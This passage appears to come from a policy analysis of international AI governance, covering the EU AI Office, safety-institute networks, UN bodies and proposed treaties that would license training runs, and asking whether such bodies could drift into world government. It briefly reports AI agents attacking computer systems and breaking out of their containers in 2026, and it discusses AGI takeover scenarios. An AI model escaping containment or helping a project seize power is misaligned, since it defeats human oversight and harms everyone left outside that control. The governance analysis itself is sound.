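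Still, this was a modest bid for power. The Commission asked for 53 posts, 15 of which it would fill with existing staff, and budgeted about €12 million for 2026 and 2027. It also proposed giving up its power to make industry codes of practice valid across the Union, which suggests that it was not interested only in its own growth.

The weakness of national authorities probably mattered most. Several governments were late in choosing the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the Commission said they had trouble finding specialists. Handing the hardest cases to Brussels spared them the expense. The same weakness helps to explain the postponement, because companies could not comply with high-risk rules while technical standards were missing and some national supervisors did not yet exist. It is therefore the only one of the four causes that accounts for both halves of the law. It does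 not fit exactly into any of Haas's three kinds of spillover, because national governments had barely begun the work, so nobody was pressing them to give up an established task.

American pressure may also have contributed to the delay. In August 2025 President Trump threatened further tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. But this pressure cannot explain why the Office became stronger, since most of the companies it now supervises are American.

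### What governments changed in the draft

The rival reading is that governments made these choices knowingly. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI*, all the institutions agreed on central oversight where one company makes both the model and the system, but the Council added the exceptions and a role for judges in inspections. The Council of the EU's working document *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects comments from 21 of the 27 governments on a single compromise draft. Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* reported that the common position the governments' ambassadors settled on 13 March "puts the brakes on the Commission's ambitions".

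A comparison of the proposal with the final law bears this out.

| Question | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law as adopted, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the Office's powers to enforce and fine? | The Commission, in a later rule | Parliament and governments, in the law itself |
| Who supervises infrastructure, police, border, financial and court systems whose maker also built the model? | The AI Office | National authorities |
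| Who checks high-risk systems that need outside assessment before sale? | The Commission, which may hire testing bodies | Testing bodies, acting for the Commission |
| When do the high-risk duties start? | When the Commission finds that standards and guidance are ready, with final deadlines | On fixed dates |
| Who sets the terms for trying out AI in vehicles and aircraft on real roads and routes? | The Commission and interested governments, by agreement | Each government that allows it, after notifying the Commission |

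In every row, the legislators left the Commission with less discretion than it had wanted. They were willing to give the Office strong powers if they defined those powers themselves. According to a Council of the EU compromise text, the new article was modelled on earlier laws about platforms and product safety, so governments were also copying rules they had already seen in use.

The record therefore fits Moravcsik's account better on the main decision. Governments saw the transfer coming, argued over it for seven months and set its limits. No crisis pushed them into starting, because the Commission made its proposal before AI agents attacked real computer systems in 2026. But the governments were responding to a draft that only the Commission could write, about an Office it had founded before the law existed. Without that draft, they would probably not have taken up the subject in 2025.

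Some of the Office's later growth could also happen without another vote. Its remit covers every system inside the largest platforms and, outside the fields kept for national authorities, every system that a model's maker builds on its own model. If companies such as Google and Meta put AI into more of their services, the Office will supervise more of the economy without any change to the law's text. Pierson's argument about gradual loss of control would apply better to that growth than to the law of 2026. The Commission plans to review the Office's new powers along with the whole Act in August 2029.

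### The safety institutes change their name

The Office could gain these powers because the Union already had majority voting, a court that governments obey, and national police who will help Commission officials enter premises. AI bodies outside the Union have none of these.

Britain and the United States announced the first public institutes for testing advanced AI in November 2023. A year later, in San Francisco, nine countries and the European Union, represented by its AI Office, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as chair. Members share research, test the same models together and compare their methods, which is useful because small differences in how a test is run can change its result. The network has no treaty, cannot demand access to models, and cannot stop members from ignoring its joint findings.

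The British and American governments soon changed the purpose of their institutes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and turned it towards crime and national security. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was told to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A founding member of the network was now expected to resist the kind of regulator the network might become. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over its coordination.

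The new name dropped safety, which was the reason for founding the network, and kept measurement, which was its method. This looks like the ILO's retreat into neutral technical services when its members could not agree on anything more ambitious. The change may also have kept the network alive, since the American government could still take part in measurement work after it turned against international regulation. Mitrany would have seen some promise in that, because if governments ever want to certify one another's AI tests, they will need people who already measure the same things in the same way. So far, however, the network has encapsulated around a narrower task than the one it began with.

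### The United Nations and the Paris Call

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, an Independent International Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. They summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks each year, and the Assembly told them to make their work relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments and others, planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its chairs write a summary, which is not binding. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

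The Assembly adopted that plan without a vote. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States, the largest AI power, and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although the panel may not make recommendations and is about as weak as an international body can be. The UN's climate panel also began by summarising research, and governments later relied on its reports when they negotiated binding treaties. The new panel is most likely to matter in the same way, and the American government had evidently considered that possibility.

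The Security Council is the only UN body that can bind every member. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, so it could in principle order them to control dangerous AI. It held its first meeting on AI in July 2023 and discussed it again in September 2025 and September 2026. But China and the United States, which have the strongest AI companies, can each veto any order that would restrict them.

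France sought commitments from a smaller group. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to have AI tested externally "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and each signatory judges what is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

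Companies signed alongside governments, which is unusual, so the promises come from those who would have to keep them, though for now a signatory that breaks them risks only embarrassment. The arrangement could also produce the pressure Haas described if companies that pay for outside tests start demanding that their competitors do the same.

### Washington's objection

The American position hardened in 2025. In February the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration of an AI summit in Paris. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. The next day, however, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI.

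In 2026 the US government changed its attitude to oversight more than its attitude to international bodies. On 29 September leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. In early December the White House said six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These arrangements are domestic, and a president can change or drop them.

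The administration thus accepts that outsiders should check the most advanced AI, and disagrees with the Norwegian and Finnish call mainly about who the outsiders should be. But the country's companies that sell general-purpose models in the European Union already answer to the AI Office, and can avoid this only by leaving the European market.

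## Whether narrow AI bodies would become a world government

In February 2026 the United States voted against a UN panel on AI that may only summarise research, so a world government able to overrule Washington looks very remote. But according to the drift argument, governments could create one without wanting to, if they accepted one modest body and then, whenever it ran into difficulty, chose to extend its powers slightly rather than let it fail.

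### The argument at its strongest

Suppose an accident much worse than the break-in at Hugging Face leads the American and Chinese governments to create an agency that licenses large training runs, because each wants to know what the other is building. The agency's task looks narrow, and most parliaments approve it quickly. Other countries join because only members get chips and models.

An agency with a narrow AI mandate soon needs more tasks. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes three ways in which higher-level authority outgrows its limits. The paper is about highly capable AI systems in governing roles, but all three could apply to an agency run by people. National legislatures see that the higher level does its first job well and give it others. In a crisis, it acts beyond its mandate, and governments approve the action afterwards if it works. Because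 hard problems cross legal boundaries, a body that can see how they connect always has a reason to ask for more authority in the name of coordination. Legislatures may authorise each transfer democratically and still end up with much less to decide.

The agency's authority grows because AI changes fast. After an emergency in which the agency had to wait for a unanimous vote, members let its director act alone. They also close their own testing offices, move their chips to sites the agency monitors, and write its licences into contracts and insurance policies. These are sunk costs of the kind Pierson described. Banks, hospitals and armies all use AI by then, so the agency's authority over AI gives it authority over much else. It passes all four tests, though no parliament has voted on whether it should.

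Some people openly propose parts of this sequence. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) recommended starting with light cooperation, because powerful states would disagree about anything stronger. It cited the GATT trade agreement's gradual change into the WTO as an example of a loose arrangement becoming stronger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four steps: national rules, an international agency, an agreement to secure chips, and a joint project led by the United States. If governments accepted the whole plan at the start, this would be gradual federation. But a government could adopt the national rules without wanting the joint project, and might then find each further step hard to refuse.

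### An agency that licenses training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a full draft treaty that includes a licence for AI training runs. They want governments to stop anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until it can be done safely. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act normally imposes its extra duties on model makers. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

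Scher and colleagues put every control they think necessary into one treaty, so their plan doesn't involve gradual expansion. But their explanations show why a limit on training might lead to other controls. Suppose governments created only the licence and an agency to issue it. The table sets out what the agency might ask for next.

| Next task | Technical link to licensing | Who would push | Who could block it | New consent needed? |
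|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking advanced chips | Very strong | Agency staff, licensed companies, security officials | States that make or design chips | Yes, and national reporting laws |
| Inspecting data centres | Very strong | Governments that suspect each other | Each country, for sites on its territory | Yes, unless the founding treaty covers it |
| Controlling research | Weak at first, stronger each year | Safety researchers, agency staff | States with leading laboratories; national courts | Yes, and new criminal laws |
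| Policing theft of models | Moderate | Companies that own the models | Every state, over its own police | Yes, but national police could act without the agency |
| Licensing the use of models | Strong once a dangerous model exists | Agency staff and the public, after an accident | Nearly every government and industry | Yes, on a large scale |

The agency can refuse a licence only to someone who applies, so it needs to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues propose moving any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored site. Companies that obeyed the licensing rules would probably support this because it would expose rivals that didn't. This is the political spillover Haas expected. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would be a problem because China would object to its membership. Scher and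 colleagues suggest copying the agreement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites. The governments of the main chip-making countries could trace exports themselves, a limited fix like the one for coke freight in 1955. The agency would then have less reason to take on the job.

Inspectors would need to enter data centres because, with current technology, outsiders cannot reliably tell whether chips are training a new model or running an old one. The American and Chinese governments would both want to see inside the other's sites. But even in this ambitious draft, a surprise inspection needs both governments' agreement, so Washington could veto an inspection of an American site. Similarly, after Iraq, each government decided for itself whether to accept the IAEA's stronger inspections.

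Research control becomes necessary because training takes less and less computation, as Ho and colleagues had pointed out. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year, so a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, less than half the level at which their draft requires permission. The agency could keep lowering its thresholds, or governments could forbid research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues prefer the ban, since otherwise consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible. Inspectors would interview researchers, check where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and about 70,000 people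 attend the main AI conferences. Universities would resist, and American courts might treat the ban as a restriction on speech.

Lowering the thresholds would be much easier. The draft lets the agency's director lower them at once if delay would be dangerous, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the American and Chinese governments extend it. The other members have no vote. The agency could then go from supervising a few companies to thousands of small firms and university departments without a new task or treaty. This is the most plausible form of drift in the example.

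Theft matters because someone who copies a finished model needs no training run and therefore no licence. Companies would welcome help in catching thieves, but governments have cooperated against crime through Interpol since 1923 while keeping control of their own police, and Interpol still cannot arrest anyone. If the thief worked for a government, that government's police would not help catch them.

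Controlling how models are used would change the agency's character more than any other task. Scher and colleagues warn that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, controls on training will not be enough, and governments will need more invasive controls on its use. That condition has looked closer to being met since OpenAI's agents broke out of their containers in 2026. An agency that licensed use would supervise hospitals, banks and ministries as well as AI laboratories. It would also face opposition from every regulator whose field it entered, and European governments have already kept the AI Office from supervising police, border and court systems.

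### The enlarged agency and the four tests

If the agency took on every task except control over the use of models, it might bind nearly all states, because the United States and China could pressure most of the others through sanctions and access to chips. It would act in few fields, though it would have some influence over the electronics trade and some computer science. Of the steps in the table, only licensing the use of models would clearly give it the range of a government.

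The agency would depend on its members for enforcement. Scher and colleagues expect it to rely mainly on national intelligence services, and think that giving it an adequate intelligence service of its own would be unprecedented and unnecessary. Their draft allows members to impose sanctions on a country that breaks the rules and, as a last resort, to sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its facilities. The agency could recommend these actions, but governments would carry them out, and none could safely do so against the United States or China.

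Leaving would be much harder than it was for Britain. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. Most members would therefore be unable to leave in practice, which meets the fourth test. The superpowers could leave, because no one could make them surrender their chips.

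The draft also lets the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, amend the treaty by agreement among its members. Other parties may make suggestions, but the Council need not adopt them. This gives the agency much of a government's ability to extend its own powers, and two national governments would control that ability. The arrangement would be a joint protectorate over AI rather than a world government, but countries such as Brazil and Indonesia might notice little difference.

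### What may make AI different

An AI agency could grow faster than an aviation or nuclear power agency, partly because more industries use AI. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, say that advanced AI is more like electricity than a specific weapon in its potential to transform other activities. The reach of an agency that supervised AI could widen as businesses adopted the technology, much as the AI Office's workload will grow if large platforms add more AI.

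Electricity has no world regulator, although every economy depends on it. Srivastava and Bullock describe governments seeking what India calls "sovereign AI", and quote a French commission's warning that weak control of the technology makes a country dependent on others. Even people who favour global rules disagree about their scope. Robert Whitfield, who chairs a working group on AI in the World Federalist Movement, reported that its members had argued over whether a global regime should cover AI alone, all digital technologies or all disruptive ones. They set the question aside and added "disruptive technologies" to the group's name.

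European law spread from trade to pensions and working hours because private parties could bring cases and national judges followed the rulings. No existing proposal gives an AI agency a similar mechanism. In Scher and colleagues' draft, disputes go to the Executive Council. A company that was refused a licence could complain to its government, but no judge would rule on the complaint and set a precedent that extended the agency's authority to a new field. An agency with nearly 200 members as different as Norway and North Korea would also struggle to agree on what AI should do in schools or courts, even if it agreed on rules for training runs.

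A few countries, above all Taiwan and the Netherlands, also control the supply of advanced chips. Uranium is much more widely spread, so the IAEA never had such an easy way to reach almost everyone. But the chip supply belongs to governments and companies, which would let an agency use it as leverage only while that suited them. Srivastava and Bullock note that the United States already uses export controls on chips against China. Washington has little reason to hand that power to officials it cannot dismiss, and China has a strong incentive to weaken it by building its own chip factories.

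Emergencies are a more serious concern. AI incidents can spread within hours, and Scher and colleagues thought this justified letting a director change limits before governments had discussed the change. A change that worked would be hard to reverse after 30 days. The European Central Bank gained much of its present role in a similar way, after Draghi's promise in 2012. Yet emergencies often strengthen national governments, as in 2020, when most of them closed their borders against the WHO's advice.

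Automated monitoring is the feature with the least precedent. International agencies depend on their members for information and enforcement, which is one of the main reasons they stay weak. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices built into chips could eventually show whether the chips are training or running a model, reducing the need for inspectors. They also mention, but do not adopt, a design in which chips stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. An agency that controlled these licences could punish a country without needing an army, a court or a bank of its own, and a member that left might lose the computing its hospitals and factories ran on.

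These devices are still at an early stage, and governments would have to agree to install them. The United States and China would almost certainly want to hold the keys themselves. If each had to approve every licence, either could switch off the other's chips, and neither the agency nor the other members could stop it. This is another reason to consider who might control a global AI system instead of building it up task by task.

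### Control by one state or a small club

*AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a project might become a de facto world government simply by being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought uses AGI to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project's leaders would decide whose instructions the AI followed. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm its rivals before they could respond. After that, it would give up power only if it chose to.

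This argument does not depend on any of the steps in the drift claim, because the project would gain its power through AI capability. It does require a very large and fast improvement in AI, concentrated in one project, and Forethought says we do not know how fast or concentrated such an improvement would be. Other countries might also stop the project by withholding chipmaking equipment or threatening war. A private company would be the least likely to succeed because its own government could take it over.

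Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes as a remedy a project run by several democracies. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply parts of the chip industry. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Other countries that also stopped would receive cheap access to its AI and a small share of the profits, while those that refused would lose all trade in AI.

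The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and the other founders 15 per cent together. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so Washington could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. The founders together would hold 67 per cent, just enough to decide without anyone else. The project's data centres would be spread among the founders. To stop the United States from seizing the project, every founding government could shut down the data centres and would hold part of the encrypted model.

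A club like this might pass all four tests within a few years, because AGI would affect every field at once and countries outside would need access to it. Forethought recognises the problem that outsiders would find a coalition harder to resist than a single government. Sharing control among democracies would make a dictatorship less likely, but it might make a world government more likely, and most people would have no vote in that government.

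Scher and colleagues answer the objection that their treaty would help authoritarian governments by arguing that an agreement to halt the race would be the safer choice. They admit that tracking chips and researchers could be abused, but they think that without a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is near and would obey its makers. If either assumption is wrong, a permanent system for monitoring scientists would be a large sacrifice.

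### Thiel, the world federalists and the case for many weak bodies

In an October 2024 Hoover Institution interview, Peter Thiel described how a drift toward world government might start. Two novels written around 1900 imagine a charismatic ruler taking over the world without explaining why people would submit. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons supplied the missing reason, because frightened people will give up much more for safety. He argued that controlling AI would require somebody to "monitor every keystroke everywhere", and that a single world state would face no check from outside. He also wondered how high taxes would go if nobody could move to another country.

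The point about outside checks is a good one that people who favour stronger institutions should answer, because a world government would have no neighbours to lose people and money to if it were badly run, as a national government does. Thiel's point about monitoring is also better than it may sound, since Scher and colleagues cited the danger of having to monitor ordinary computers as a reason to restrict research.

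History gives less support to the idea that fear would make governments accept a general authority. In 1946, after Hiroshima, a film warned Americans that they must choose one world or none, and the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled the most dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the IAEA, founded eleven years later, was much weaker than the proposed authority. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), some scholars see less agreement about the dangers of AI today than there was about the bomb in 1945. Fear has expanded narrow bodies, as it did the FATF after September 2001, but it has not produced a general authority.

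Lichtenberg points out that if people who want AI rules are unwittingly serving the Antichrist, as Thiel's religious version of the argument implies, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. Yet design matters most, since a treaty that lapses after ten years unless members renew it is much less dangerous than one that two governments can rewrite.

Some world federalists agree with Thiel about what controlling AI would take but draw the opposite conclusion. Crawford (2025), in *Does the World Need a Government?*, summarises an August 2025 meeting at Birkbeck College in London, where Whitfield argued that reliable enforcement against advanced AI is hard to imagine without a world government, and that this might prove critical for the future of humanity. If Whitfield is right, narrow AI bodies would either fail or have to become something much larger.

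*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, disputes that premise. It compares the AI race to a stag hunt, in which all the hunters must stay at their posts to catch a stag, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only if they stop trusting the others. On this view, governments and companies would slow down together if they could see that everyone else was doing so. That would require reliable checks and a witness that everyone believed, such as a citizens' assembly independent of laboratories and governments, but not a single world power to force them.

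The comparison fits only governments that would rather share a safe pace than win. A government confident that it could control a superior AI might prefer to win, even with a witness present. Assurance also gets harder as more people become able to build dangerous systems, because one careless group could undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Still, Landemore and Tang are probably right about the United States and China for now. Neither could be forced to slow down, so any agreement between them will depend on assurance.

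Others at the London meeting wanted stronger institutions without a single government. Nils Gilman of the Berggruen Institute, a research organisation, proposed specialised bodies with narrow authority, modelled on the IAEA because it began by promoting nuclear power and came to police the spread of weapons. The IAEA shows that a technical body can gain real authority within its subject, although it did so in one field and over nearly seventy years. Aaron McKeil of the London School of Economics cast doubt on larger plans, arguing that reformers had failed to consider people's national identities or to justify the hierarchies they proposed. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, also of the London School of Economics, was cautious about whether a world government would emerge, but thought a democratic one would be more stable than people often assume.

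Federalists want people to choose world government, so they are easier to argue with than people building one by stealth would be. Crawford reports a consensus that any future global polity should be democratic and federal, and leave decisions at the lowest workable level. But when the historian Joseph Baratta asked what event could persuade a busy politician to take the next step, the participants considered climate change and AI and could not name one.

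People who expect neither danger nor salvation from a world government usually foresee a set of overlapping institutions. Klein and Patrick described such an arrangement in 2024, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* calls it a "regime complex". The AI bodies founded since 2023 fit this expectation well. They are weak, which limits both the harm they can do and the protection they can give.

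Many weak bodies could still gain joint power if their decisions triggered one another. For example, one body's certificate might become a condition for buying chips under a second agreement and for getting insurance under a third. No single body would look threatening, but a country that failed one test would lose access to everything else. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) already works partly in this way, because banks punish countries that it merely lists. So far, governments have not agreed to any such links in AI.

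Nick Bostrom, whom Thiel named as an advocate of world government, proposes a more commercial alternative in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Companies would build AGI under rules set by governments, and investors around the world would hold shares. This would spread profits more widely than control, because the government hosting the companies would still set the rules, though people with no money to invest would have no share.

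### Safeguards and how they have worked

A closed list of powers has worked best when it named what an agency could not do. ICAO has never gained control of airline routes and fares, which its founders refused to give it. The European treaties also listed the Community's powers, but governments included a catch-all article, and a court where private parties could bring cases interpreted the rest broadly. An AI agency without such a court would probably keep to its list more closely. Definitions would be the weak point, because officials who could revise the definition of AI themselves could widen the agency's remit without changing the list. Scher and colleagues concede that their own definition may be too broad and would need narrowing to exclude harmless programs such as spellcheckers.

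Useful international bodies have rarely closed because their terms expired. The Danube commission, the UN refugee agency and the FATF all began with short terms that their members renewed. Governments agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for 25 years and in 1995 extended it indefinitely. An expiry date is therefore a better way to get members to renew their consent than to stop a body from growing.

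Governments founded the satellite organisation Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States a majority of the votes, and promised to negotiate permanent ones. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973, three years late, and ended the American majority. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for an AGI project, with interim terms that end five years after AGI arrives or in 2045, whichever comes first. But in the 1960s other countries could refuse to sign new terms with the United States. A project that already had superintelligence might not need their signatures, so the deadline would protect other countries only if they could still shut down the data centres.

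A licensing agency could avoid the deadlock that disabled the WTO's appeal court by letting a large majority renew its powers, and by falling back to simple testing if the vote failed. The United States and China would probably demand individual vetoes anyway, which would let either end the agency at the next renewal.

Control of the budget has been the most dependable restraint. American money gave Washington influence over the ILO and the WHO, and members postponed the shipping charge that would have given an IMO fund its own income. But mainly the members who pay can use this restraint. In Scher and colleagues' treaty, only Executive Council members would fund the regular budget, so smaller countries could not restrain the agency this way. Budget control also does little to restrain a body like the FATF, which needs few staff because banks and national officials do its work. An agency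 that monitored chips automatically could also be cheap to run.

Exit clauses have worked for countries that could withstand the consequences of leaving, such as Britain, but not for Greece, which could not. The United States left the 1987 treaty banning its medium-range missiles. But North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an easy exit would defeat the purpose of an agency meant to stop dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues chose to make exit difficult for this reason.

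If the treaty must be difficult to leave, members need more control while they are in it. The treaty could let a departing country keep enough computing power to run the models its hospitals and businesses already use, and give up only the capacity to train new ones. It could also require each member's parliament to approve lowering the training threshold below a stated floor. It would also help to follow Thiel's advice on trade treaties and have people who doubt the agreement negotiate it, because they will read the details.
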